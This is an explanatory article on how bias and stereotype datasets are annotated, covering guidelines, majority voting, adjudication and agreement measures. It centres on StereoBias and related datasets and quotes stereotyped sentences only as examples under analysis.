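# Annotating bias and stereotypes in English sentences: guidelines, majority voting, senior adjudication and Fleiss' kappa

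## How a sentence comes to be labelled as biased or stereotyping

In bias annotation, people called annotators read sentences and mark each one as biased, stereotyping or neither. They usually work from guidelines, which are written definitions, rules and examples that explain when a label applies. Annotators often disagree about the same sentence, so many projects collect several judgements per sentence and reduce them to one. The label published in the dataset is called the final label, or gold label.

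Neither "stereotype" nor "bias" has a single agreed meaning. A stereotype is, roughly, a generalised belief about the members of a social group, such as the belief that Asians are good at mathematics. Bias is unfair favour or disfavour towards a person or group. Some researchers measure bias by counting stereotypes, while others treat the two as separate properties, so that a sentence can have one without the other. In *StereoDetect*, Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that many earlier works had not clearly distinguished stereotypes from stereotypical bias.

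### What the labels are for

One use of labelled sentences is to train detectors, which are programs that take in a sentence and put out a label. The makers of a detector hold back some of the labelled sentences and count how often its output matches the human label. Labelled sentences can also be used only for testing. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), for instance, describes a test of stereotype detectors on an existing dataset and on a validated sample of 134 sentences from real-world text. In either case the human label is treated as correct, so any error in it becomes an error in the detector or in its score.

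Researchers also use labelled sentences to test language models, which generate text by predicting likely words. In the simplest test, researchers pair a stereotyping sentence with one that reverses the stereotype and record which one the model assigns the higher probability. A model with no preference should favour the stereotyping sentence about half the time. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) both still use datasets made for this test in 2020. Companies run related tests on their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a question-and-answer bias benchmark in its safety evaluations.

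Content moderation is a third use, and its definition of a stereotype can be much narrower. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans "harmful stereotypes", which it defines as dehumanising comparisons historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups. The belief that Asians are good at mathematics is a clear stereotype but not a dehumanising comparison. A detector trained on a dataset with the broad definition would therefore flag sentences that a moderator applying Meta's rule would leave up.

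### The usual procedure

In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) set out the steps that the literature recommends for labelling text of any kind. They then read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, published up to 2022, to see how many teams reported following those steps.

A team first collects sentences from websites or older datasets, or pays people to write them. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample may contain too few to be useful. If the team searches for stereotypes instead, its sentences will differ from those its detector will later process.

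Next, the team decides which labels to use and writes guidelines for choosing between them. Klie and colleagues recommend a pilot study, in which a few people label a small batch full of difficult cases and the team rewrites the parts of the guidelines that confused them. If the guidelines change much after that, annotators may have to relabel earlier sentences. Only 22% of the papers with human annotators mentioned a pilot, and 60% described the labels, showed the annotation screen or released the guidelines in some form.

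The annotators then label the sentences without seeing each other's choices. The copy of StereoSet, one of the 2020 datasets, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, includes five people's votes beside each final label. One item describes people in Ethiopia as "very thin and good at distance running", and all five voters marked it as a stereotype. Another describes a child who became a musician, "had some difficulty with drugs" and did not finish school. Three voters marked it as a stereotype and two as an anti-stereotype, a statement that goes against the stereotype. A sentence like the second, on which the annotators disagree, is a split sentence.

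The team then measures how much the annotators agree. The simplest measure is observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs who gave a sentence the same label, averaged over all sentences. Five voters make ten pairs. All ten pairs agree about the Ethiopian runners and four agree about the musician, so observed agreement over these two sentences is 0.7.

Annotators would agree on some labels even if none of them read the sentences. Two people who choose yes or no by tossing coins will match about half the time, and two people who say no to nearly everything will match more often. Chance agreement is the level expected if labels were assigned at random in their overall proportions. Many teams with more than two annotators use Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far observed agreement exceeds chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees on every sentence, 0 when agreement is at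 the chance level, and negative when agreement is below it.

A high kappa is evidence of reliability, which means that the same procedure would give much the same labels again. Validity means that the labels measure the concept they are named after. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since annotators can apply a poor definition consistently.

After measuring agreement, the team combines the votes into one label. Under majority voting, the most common choice wins, so the musician sentence was labelled a stereotype by three votes to two. If there is no majority, or the team distrusts the result, the sentence can go to adjudication, where another person, usually a senior annotator or an expert, decides the label. In an Italian stereotype-detection task at EVALITA, a campaign for evaluating language technology, four annotators labelled each text,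 a majority vote settled the category where possible, and a "super-judge" decided the rest.

The last step is to publish the dataset. Many datasets contain only the final labels, though Klie and colleagues advise teams to release the individual votes as well. A team can also replace the single answer with a soft label, which records the distribution of votes. The Italian task did this for the presence of a stereotype, so one yes among four votes gives 0.25 and three give 0.75.

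The step from votes to labels is often the hardest to reconstruct. Among the labelling projects that Klie and colleagues examined, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% reported that skilled annotators had decided the labels by hand, and 46% described their method unclearly or not at all.

### The making of StereoBias

StereoBias is a dataset of 5,012 English sentences, each with one label for bias and one for stereotype. Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025) built it for *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*. They needed both labels on the same sentences to test whether a program that learns to recognise stereotypes also gets better at recognising bias. The project illustrates the common procedure well because it includes every step, from written guidelines to a senior annotator.

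The sentences came from two older datasets. One is StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), which contains 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete or continue a text. Paid workers in the United States wrote the items online, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on its labels.

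CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), contains 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a social group, and one is more stereotyping than the other.

Tomar and colleagues took the stereotypical versions from StereoSet and added neutral ones for balance. Some StereoSet items are single sentences with a blank, which they filled with the stereotypical word. Others have an opening sentence and a choice of second sentences. They joined the opening sentence to the second one, so a "sentence" in StereoBias is sometimes a short passage. They used only the more stereotyping sentence from each CrowS-Pairs pair. CrowS-Pairs can have supplied at most 1,508 sentences, so at least 3,504 of the 5,012, or about seven in ten, must come from StereoSet.

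The older labels were not enough, so the team had people label all the sentences afresh. Neither source had a separate label for bias, and labelling a sentence "more stereotyping than its partner" does not show whether it is a stereotype when it stands alone. Tomar and colleagues also considered the existing annotations inaccurate, citing Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), who had found faults in most of the items they sampled from both datasets.

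Three annotators labelled the sentences: a woman with a doctorate in computer science, a woman with a master's degree in linguistics, and a man studying for a master's degree. Tomar and colleagues chose them for their different academic backgrounds, but all three are Indian, which the team lists as a limitation that may have influenced the labels. Most of the sentences came from Americans writing about stereotypes current in the United States. The annotators were paid, warned about offensive content, given access to mental health resources, and allowed to skip sentences they found particularly distressing.

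Each annotator judged whether each sentence was biased and whether it contained a stereotype. A sentence could receive either label, both or neither. The published examples include a sentence with a stereotype but no bias ("Women don't know how to drive") and several with bias but no stereotype. The dataset also sorts sentences by topic into religion, gender, socio-economic status, race, profession and "others".

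The guidelines contained definitions, examples and edge cases. The team discussed the guidelines with the annotators in regular meetings to resolve disagreements and make sure everyone interpreted the rules consistently. A majority vote decided the final labels. In an appendix, Tomar and colleagues add that a senior annotator reviewed "critical or unresolved conflicts".

Fleiss' kappa was 0.6239 for bias and 0.7714 for stereotype. Tomar and colleagues call both values substantial agreement, following a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch on which "substantial" runs from 0.61 to 0.80. The stereotype value is near the top of that range, while the bias value is just above the bottom.

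### Open questions about StereoBias

The paper does not make clear which definitions the annotators applied. In their introduction, Tomar and colleagues quote a psychological definition of stereotypes as beliefs about the characteristics, attributes and behaviours of members of certain groups. They take their definition of bias from a healthcare article, which defines it as prejudicial or unfair discrimination for or against a person, a group or a set of ideas. The annotators' rules are in a separate document in the project's online repository, and Tomar and colleagues do not state how closely those rules match the quoted definitions. Any difference could matter a good deal, because a reader who knows only the quoted definitions could easily decide that a sentence disparaging women's driving is prejudicial and label it as biased.

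The number of split sentences is also missing. Readers can't calculate it from kappa alone, because the same kappa can correspond to different numbers of splits, depending on prevalence, the share of all labels that fall in each category. Someone who downloads only the final labels can't tell whether all three annotators called a sentence biased or only two did.

The senior annotator's role is even less clear. Three people who each answer yes or no always produce a majority, so a tie could arise only if someone had skipped a sentence. In every other case, the sentence under review must already have had a majority label, which the senior annotator could confirm or overrule. Tomar and colleagues do not define a "critical" conflict or report how many cases were reviewed and how many labels were changed. They also do not say whether the senior annotator was one of the three annotators or a fourth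 person. These gaps matter little to the dataset if only a dozen sentences were reviewed, but if there were several hundred, a noticeable share of the labels reflects one person's judgement.

The two kappas are good evidence that these three annotators, with these guidelines and meetings, agreed well beyond chance, and that they found stereotypes easier to agree on than bias. How far the result would apply to other annotators depends partly on when the team calculated kappa. Tomar and colleagues describe the labelling as independent, but they also describe meetings to resolve disagreements. If annotators changed labels after a meeting and the team calculated kappa afterwards, the values include agreement reached through discussion.

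The choice of sentences may also have raised kappa. StereoSet's unrelated options include sentences such as "Cats have sharp claws", which are easy to label. A sample that mixes these with obvious stereotypes will tend to produce a higher kappa than a sample of doubtful cases, and Tomar and colleagues don't report a separate kappa for the doubtful cases.

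## Imposing one definition or collecting personal judgements

StereoBias contains the passage "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports", with the final labels "no bias" and "no stereotype". Many readers would hesitate over the second label, because the passage echoes a common belief about African athletes, although on a strict reading it describes one man and makes no claim about Ghanaians in general. A team can write a rule for such cases and ask annotators to follow it, or ask each annotator for a personal view and keep all the answers. The team should choose before it writes its guidelines, because the choice determines how to interpret disagreement between annotators.

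Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one definition set by the dataset's makers. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the dataset's makers treat the differences between them as data. The terms come from linguistics, where prescriptive grammar sets rules for how people should speak and descriptive grammar records how they do. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. A social media company that wants a program to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

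### Benefits and costs of each approach

If all annotators are supposed to apply the same definition, disagreement over a sentence is a sign that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the case. The team can correct the label or revise the guidelines, and it can use agreement as a rough measure of quality. Published guidelines also let outsiders see which belief the labels encode and object to it.

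*HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets in several languages, took this approach and required its 36 annotators, three per language or country, to keep strictly to long guidelines. In a pilot, the annotators labelled 100 posts each and repeated the exercise until Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, reached 0.7. They then started on the 20,000 tweets for their language or country. The pilot figure is therefore good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence of how much untrained people would agree.

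Prescriptive annotation takes a lot of work. Guideline writers need to know both the subject and the sentences, and annotators need training and enough time to look things up. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021. The team must also decide whose definition to encode, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the team may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the decision.

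Descriptive labels work like a very detailed survey that shows which sentences divide people. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in eight countries differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in all eight they considered support for mass murder very harmful. Developers can train a program to predict the distribution of votes or each annotator's view. They can also use the votes to estimate how many users would accept a moderation decision.

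But a survey needs many respondents. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs about a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the population of interest. One study of toxic language collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. StereoSet's five votes per item are far too few. Descriptive labels also fit poorly with standard training methods, which require one correct answer per sentence. Choosing that answer by majority vote discards the differences the team set out to collect.

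Disagreements are also harder to interpret in a descriptive dataset, because a careless mistake looks the same as a sincere difference of opinion. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), following work by Aroyo and Welty, lists three sources of disagreement. The first is a vague task. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators could label Berlin as a place or an organisation, and a simple rule would tell them which to choose. The second is a text with too little context, such as a post containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed, where the right label depends on who wrote it. The third is the annotators, whose backgrounds and experiences can lead them to different but valid judgements. Only this third source produces the differences that descriptive annotation is meant to record, so even a descriptive project has to explain its task clearly.

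### Datasets that leave the choice unmade

According to Röttger and colleagues, most dataset makers have neither imposed one definition nor set out to collect personal judgements, which leaves their datasets in an "undesirable middle ground" with no clear use. A typical team gives its annotators a short definition that leaves plenty of room for personal judgement, then publishes one label per sentence as if everyone had applied the same rule. A company can't rely on these labels to enforce a policy, because they don't follow one definition consistently. A researcher can't use them as a survey either, because the range of views behind them is too hard to interpret.

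Their own overview of 11 English datasets on hate speech and abuse only modestly supports the word "most". They placed four datasets on the descriptive side, five on the prescriptive side and two on neither. The overview was selective, though, and some of the datasets' makers had leaned one way without stating a choice. One of the two datasets placed on neither side had 11 detailed criteria, but some of them, such as whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, depend on the annotator's own judgement.

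Other surveys found similar problems with definitions. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) compared the definitions behind 20 English datasets. Most of the datasets' creators wanted to train programs that sort texts into fixed categories, which requires consistent labels, yet many used definitions that left room for unintended subjectivity. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found no reported definition for 23 of them.

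"No clear use" is too strong for datasets in which most sentences are clear. Röttger and colleagues themselves note that annotators can agree very well on clear cases of hate and non-hate with minimal guidelines. The labels for such cases will be much the same under either approach, so failing to choose between them mainly affects the doubtful cases.

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

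To test how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts from Davidson and colleagues' 2017 hate speech dataset. Röttger's team chose only posts whose three original annotators had split two to one, 100 with a majority for "hateful" and 100 with a majority against. They then recruited 60 annotators in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every annotator labelled all 200 posts.

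Annotators in the first group were told to judge whether they personally felt a post was hateful, ignoring what other people might think. Those in the second group were told to set their own feelings aside and judge whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using a link to detailed guidelines. The third group, a control, answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

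| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The two figures for that group imply chance agreement of about 67%, so kappa is low even though agreement was 74%. The short definition did not improve on personal judgement. The posts that divided the control group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the personal-judgement group, which suggests that people given only a one-sentence definition fall back on their own views.

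The result is good evidence that detailed guidelines can produce agreement, even on posts chosen because they had divided people before. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the guidelines alone, because the prompts in the paper's appendix also asked the guideline group, but not the control group, to set feelings aside. The guidelines are the more likely cause of such a large gap, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the request.

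High agreement also doesn't make the imposed definition right. Suppose the guidelines had told annotators to mark a post as hateful if and only if it contained a word from a fixed list. Agreement would have been almost perfect, but the labels would have missed every hateful post without those words.

The posts concerned hate speech, so the result may not fully apply to stereotypes. Annotators can often tell from a post alone whether it is abusive and which group it targets. To recognise a stereotype, they may also need to know what people commonly believe about a group, which may not be clear from the sentence. Detailed guidelines could therefore help less when annotating stereotypes.

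### Objections to imposing a definition

No guideline covers every case, as Röttger and colleagues concede. Even the law leaves room for interpretation. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), legal experts judged whether tweets could be prosecuted as hate speech. They disagreed about whether some tweets could incite violence, where the line falls between defamation and hate speech, and how a tweet related to current events.

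Khurana and colleagues reply that a clear definition can at least limit disagreement to borderline cases and state where the border lies. They compare "Throw tomatoes at them!" with "Gun them down!". Both call for violence, but guidelines can specify how severe a call must be before it counts. The experiment is consistent with this reply, since on average only about 6% of annotator pairs in the guideline group disagreed about a post.

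Annotators' own views can also influence their labels when the guidelines are explicit. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of racial bias in hate speech annotation in which targeted instructions reduced the bias but did not remove it. They recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive work, so that people with different assumptions can catch each other's errors. An assumption that all the annotators share will raise their agreement, so disagreement between them won't reveal it.

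The most basic objection to imposing one definition is that someone has to choose it. Wang and colleagues argue that prescriptive guidelines reflect the outlook of the researchers who wrote them, including their values and cultural norms. Definitions also go out of date. Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so labels based on an old policy may not match the current one.

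Röttger and colleagues can answer that written guidelines at least let people see and challenge the chosen belief. That is a partial answer, because people who object to a published definition had no say when the team adopted it. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to document their own value judgements as well. Descriptive annotation doesn't remove the problem either, since the team still decides whom to ask and what to ask them.

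The question annotators are asked can matter even when the criteria stay the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy and a code for online comments. They showed people 2,000 images or texts for each. Some participants only reported whether an item had particular features, such as obscene language in a comment, and the researchers counted it as a violation if it had any of the listed features. Other participants saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each item under each method.

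The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Programs trained on the feature labels then found more violations than people who had judged the rule directly. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to a verdict on someone.

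They add that annotators judge features under both of Röttger's approaches, because "does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" is a different question from "does this post break the rules?". Annotators who decided whether a sentence contains a stereotype were also judging a feature. Even on a platform that banned all stereotypes, a detector trained on their labels would probably flag more sentences than human moderators would.

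### Designs between the two

A team can impose some parts of its definition and leave others to annotators' judgement. Khurana and colleagues divide a definition of hate speech into five parts: the groups that can be targets, whether dominant groups count, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of reference to the group the text must contain, and what consequences it might have. A team could fix four of these and leave the list of target groups open to learn which groups annotators regard as targets. Disagreement about the target groups would then be a finding, while disagreement about the other parts would be an error. The team would need to ask a separate question about each part, because it couldn't tell from a single yes-or-no answer which part caused the disagreement.

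In the Open Stereotype corpus (2025), the annotators created the categories themselves. Lo, Stranisci and colleagues, in *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian*, began with 1,022 tweets and headlines that an earlier project had already labelled as stereotyping. Five researchers copied out the words that expressed a stereotype and restated it in a short sentence, such as "migrants are privileged". Two of them worked on almost every text, and together they produced 3,578 pairs of excerpt and explanation. The team standardised the wording and dropped explanations that occurred only once, which left 248 distinct stereotypes. Three annotators, who had very few instructions, then sorted these independently under ten labels they invented and merged the labels into five broader groups.

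All three annotators created a label called "Dangerous", but they used it differently. One associated it with invasion, another included the spread of disease, and the third included stealing and cheating, which the other two had put under "Criminal". The annotators put the belief that "they are nomads" under "Privileged", "Different from us" and "Invader". Among the broader groups, one annotator had "Immoral", another "Worsen our lives" and the third "Ruin of Italy".

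Lo and colleagues conclude that people conceive of stereotypes in highly subjective ways. Some of the variation would probably have appeared anyway, because there are many reasonable ways to sort 248 items into five groups. The three annotators describe themselves briefly in the paper. One is a white Italian woman with no migrant background, and another is a woman who is a second-generation migrant. The paper links the first woman's "us and them" categories to her position. The corpus has only one annotator from each background, so it can't show whether the background or the individual made the difference.

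Lo and colleagues call their scheme descriptive, which is accurate for the categories. But the earlier project had already determined that every text contained a stereotype, so the annotators could disagree only about which stereotype it was and how to describe it. The corpus therefore offers little evidence about whether a sentence contains a stereotype at all, which is the question in StereoBias. A team could still run a similar exercise before writing its guidelines, to find out how its annotators understand the words it plans to use.

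### Finding out why annotators disagree

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the causes of disagreement before a team commits to final labels. The team breaks each category into yes-or-no criteria, collects several answers to each and looks for two faults. A criterion is unstable if the votes are often nearly tied on sentences where at least one annotator answered yes. Categories overlap if criteria from different categories apply to the same sentence. Annotators can then agree on what the sentence contains and still choose different labels.

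Rair and colleagues tried the method on commercial documents, where experts wanted to sort sentences by the reason each one gives a buyer: performance, user experience and brand, or obligation and safety. A fourth category held sentences that give no reason. Five language models judged each of 4,699 sentences against nine criteria. The least stable criterion was whether a sentence presents an action as mandatory. On this criterion, the models nearly tied on 38.2% of the sentences where any model answered yes. Rair and colleagues attribute this to vague wording, since "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or in practice. Of the 1,951 sentences with at least one yes on any criterion, 44.6% fell into two or more categories.

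Five procurement experts then labelled 389 of the sentences, choosing one category for each, and their kappa was only about 0.28. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the sentences to which at least one criterion applied. The models' answers had also overlapped most at this boundary. Of the other two boundaries, the experts split on about 15% of sentences at the one where the models' answers overlapped more, and on about 17% at the one where they overlapped less. The method therefore found the boundary where the experts disagreed most, but three boundaries provide only weak evidence that it can rank them.

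The experts also saw some sentences twice, and each repeated their earlier choice 71% to 90% of the time. Some of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals judging inconsistently, which researchers on a descriptive project could easily mistake for a difference in belief.

These percentages don't apply to stereotype datasets, because the task had nothing to do with bias and language models supplied the answers to the criteria. The distinction between the two faults is still useful because they need different fixes. A team can reword an unstable criterion, but overlapping categories need a rule about which one wins or permission to choose both. StereoBias avoids the overlap by labelling bias and stereotype separately. If "biased", "stereotyping" and "neither" were exclusive options, annotators would split over sentences that fit both of the first two. The method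 can't show whether a near tie reflects poor wording or a real difference in belief, and a team that wants descriptive data may have left the wording open on purpose.

### Where StereoBias fits

Tomar and colleagues don't state which approach they took, but their procedure is prescriptive in form. The guidelines and meetings were meant to make everyone apply the same rules. Using three hand-picked annotators also fits a prescriptive approach, since Wang and colleagues consider small, selected groups easier to train to share one interpretation than large online crowds.

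If StereoBias is prescriptive, each sentence that annotators disagreed on points to a misapplied rule or a gap in the guidelines, and the meetings were the natural place to find out which. Tomar and colleagues don't report whether the meetings led to any changes in the guidelines. This omission is common. Wang and colleagues found 24 hate speech datasets whose makers held such meetings, and only 10 of those makers mentioned refining their guidelines as a result.

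Tomar and colleagues' choice of annotators sounds more descriptive. They wanted people with different backgrounds because they regard bias and stereotypes as subjective and hoped for a well-rounded perspective. A descriptive dataset would include the differences between those perspectives in the published result, but in StereoBias they could influence the labels only through the meetings, the vote and the senior annotator's review.

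The kappa of 0.77 for stereotypes in StereoBias isn't comparable to the 0.78 that Röttger's guideline group reached, because earlier annotators had disagreed on all of Röttger's posts, whereas StereoBias includes many easy neutral sentences. Comparing the stereotype kappa with the lower one for bias in StereoBias is more informative, because the same three people judged the same sentences for both. The guidelines may have defined bias less precisely than stereotype, or the annotators may have kept applying their own ideas of fairness. A prescriptive team would need to know which, because better wording could fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

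## Writing guidelines that separate bias, stereotype and neutral statement

Definitions of a stereotype are usually one sentence long. To make one usable, the team has to turn it into questions that two annotators would answer the same way, such as whether the belief has to be common, whether it has to be harmful, and whether a remark about one person is enough. Existing datasets differ on these points, and in some the annotator decides.

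### From a definition to a test

Tomar and colleagues quote a definition of stereotypes that covers any belief about the characteristics or behaviour of a group's members. Taken literally, it would include "nurses work in hospitals", because the belief doesn't have to be exaggerated or harmful. They later describe stereotypes as "harmful and widespread assumptions", which adds two conditions and excludes the sentence about nurses. Their definition of bias requires unfair discrimination, and their example, "We should hire him as a software engineer because he is from India", recommends an action. But most of the sentences they publish as examples of bias describe people or express opinions, so annotators also had to know whether an unfair opinion counts as discrimination.

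Shejole and Bhattacharyya tried to make the definition more exact when they built StereoDetect, a dataset based partly on StereoSet. They describe a stereotype by five elements: a target group, a relation, an attribute, a community and a time interval. "Hispanics love to dance" becomes (Hispanics, love to, dance, United States, 2020–21). They list the relation separately because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse a stereotype while the group and the attribute stay the same. They include the community and the time interval because beliefs vary between communities and over time. Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century, and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first.

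The last two elements are the most useful to an annotator. An annotator can answer "Was this a common belief in the United States in 2020?", though they may have to look it up, while "Is this a common belief?" has no general answer.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya also separate four concepts that other datasets mix. A stereotype is an overgeneralisation about a group that most of a society endorses. An anti-stereotype is an overgeneralisation that the society doesn't expect, such as "Football players are weak". Stereotypical bias means judging an individual by a stereotype about their group. Bias is the broader term for favour or disfavour, which may be a personal attitude and need not involve a stereotype. The dataset labels the last two simply as "bias", and has separate labels for neutral sentences that mention a social group and those that don't.

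StereoDetect distinguishes stereotype from bias differently than StereoBias does. In StereoDetect, the distinction depends mainly on whom the sentence is about. An overgeneralisation about a whole group is a stereotype or an anti-stereotype, while an opinion about an individual is bias. One worked example labels "The ethiopian man went to the river and he is very tall" as bias, although few people would call it unfair. In StereoBias, bias means unfairness, and a sentence can be both biased and stereotyping. A detector trained on one dataset would therefore appear to make many errors on the other, even if no annotator had made a mistake.

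Shejole and Bhattacharyya wrote their rules as eight steps and used them as a prompt for language models. The model first checks whether the sentence mentions a social group. If it does, and the sentence is opinionated or about a single person, the model labels it as bias. If it is neither, the model checks whether the sentence overgeneralises and, if so, whether the belief is common (a stereotype) or contradicts a common one (an anti-stereotype).

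The sequence has two weaknesses that would also cause problems for human annotators. Nearly every stereotype is an opinion, so the test for "opinionated" sentences can catch sentences that belong under another label. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, labelled "Guitarists are rigid" as bias for this reason, although the intended label was anti-stereotype. The steps also have no label for an overgeneralisation that is neither common nor contrary to a common belief, such as "guitarists like soup".

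Shejole and Bhattacharyya report very high agreement among their human annotators, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.87 and 0.91, but both figures come from narrower yes-or-no tasks. In one, annotators checked whether a generated sentence about LGBTQ+ people reversed a stereotype. In the other, they checked whether a sentence about a group was neutral. Neither task tested whether people can choose among all five labels, and the paper says that humans find some of the distinctions difficult, including the one between bias and stereotype.

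### Asking several smaller questions

Another approach is to avoid the words "bias" and "stereotype" and ask annotators about the parts that make up each concept. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) did this for 44,671 social media posts in *Social Bias Frames*. Their example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no insult, but most listeners would infer that the speaker considers women less qualified. A yes-or-no label would not record that inference, so they asked annotators to write it down.

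Each annotator first judged whether the post could offend anyone (yes, maybe or no), whether its author meant to offend (four options from yes to no) and whether it was lewd. If the post might be offensive, the annotator then decided whether it targeted a group or only an individual. If it targeted a group, the annotator named the group, wrote two to four implied beliefs in a simple form such as "women are …", and finally judged whether the post's author seemed to belong to the group. In one post, the author complained about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. The published annotations label this post as offensive but not meant to offend, and give its implied belief as Koreans "have weird names".

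A stereotype label is easier to check when annotators also write down the belief they think the sentence expresses. If two annotators both mark a sentence as stereotyping but write down different beliefs, their agreement is partly accidental. However, written answers take longer to produce, and a team can't combine them by a simple vote.

The order of the questions also matters, because annotators reached the questions about groups only if they had found the post at least possibly offensive. A stereotype that an annotator considered harmless, such as a compliment about Asians and mathematics, would never reach those questions. This order suits a dataset about offensive language, but a team that wants to find all stereotypes should ask about the stereotype first.

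*FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler division. Its annotators rated 5,000 examples of text written by language models for two kinds of harm. Text is stereotyping if it describes a group, or a presumed member of it, in line with a widely held and overgeneralised view. It is demeaning if it insults or disrespects the group or member, or damages their reputation. "Demeaning" is narrower than "biased" because it leaves out unfair favour, but it is easier to recognise.

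They then ran three existing hate speech detectors on the dataset. Overall, the detectors performed almost identically, with F1 scores (which combine missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1) between 0.58 and 0.60. On text that stereotyped people without demeaning them, one detector was right 64% of the time and the other two only 25% and 22%. A single label for both harms would have hidden this difference.

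### Faults in the concept and faults in the sentences

Even good guidelines don't help when a sentence has nothing to do with stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues give an example from StereoSet, which the dataset categorizes under race. It opens with "I really like Norweigan salmon" and continues with an exchange student who became the star of either the school's art and drama performances (the "stereotype") or the football team (the "anti-stereotype").

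Some of the item's faults come from the dataset's idea of what it is measuring, and better writing could not fix them. Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group, and it is unclear which continuation an unbiased language model should prefer. Better writing could fix the other faults, which are in the sentences themselves. The opening misspells "Norwegian", treats a nationality as a race and mentions a fish instead of a person, and neither continuation is related to the opening.

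Blodgett and colleagues asked whether each dataset followed any clear definition of a stereotype, rather than imposing their own, and listed the kinds of faults they found in its items. An in-house editor then counted these faults in samples of about 100 items. The table shows the most common ones.

| Fault | Lies in | StereoSet, one sentence | StereoSet, two sentences | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
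| No harmful difference in power between the groups | Concept | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Belief is irrelevant, harmless or not a stereotype | Concept | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Unclear what counts as an anti-stereotype | Concept | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Groups or traits are not comparable | Sentences | 39 | 5 | 8 |
| Sentences are about different topics | Sentences | 32 | 49 | 10 |
| Wording is unnatural | Sentences | 35 | 34 | 30 |
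| Pair doesn't contrast a stereotype with its opposite | Sentences | 6 | 1 | 33 |
| More than one thing differs within the pair | Sentences | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Spelling, grammar or punctuation errors | Sentences | 17 | 9 | 4 |

An item can have several faults. Across the full list, sentence faults outnumber concept faults by between two and five to one, partly because the list divides sentence faults into more categories. The editor's counts are probably too low, since some faults are easy to miss.

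In a separate check, four of the paper's authors found that only 6% of StereoSet's one-sentence items, none of its two-sentence items and 3% of CrowS-Pairs had no faults. This standard is strict, because one awkward phrase is enough to fail an item. But the shares rose only to 10%, 9% and 7% when they disregarded basic problems such as spelling and inconsistent wording, so proofreading alone would not have repaired the datasets.

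StereoBias uses only one version of each item, so it avoids many of these faults, such as pairing groups that aren't comparable or versions that differ in more than one way. Relabelling the sentences could also correct wrong labels, but it doesn't fix odd sentences. For example, StereoBias includes the passage "Bengali is known for its tigers. Tigers are violent and predatory on people." Its final labels are "bias" and "stereotype", although it disparages tigers rather than people.

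Before annotation, Shejole and Bhattacharyya removed beliefs about places from StereoDetect, such as a remark that Afghanistan is torn by war. They also removed items whose writers had misunderstood the target. One such item, from StereoSet, describes "Brahmin", a Hindu social class, as a country in the Middle East.

### Reconstructing a rule from StereoBias's labels

Published labels are useful for testing a definition because a reader can look for a rule that would produce all of them. These labels come from the examples Tomar and colleagues give.

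| Passage | Bias | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Women don't know how to drive. | No | Yes |
| Blacks don't get into nature very much. | Yes | Yes |
| Gay men are vain and obsessed with their appearances. | Yes | Yes |
| Italy is shaped like a boot. Most Italians are short and have large noses. | Yes | Yes |
| Sally quickly woke up and screamed like a little girl due to the pain. | Yes | No |
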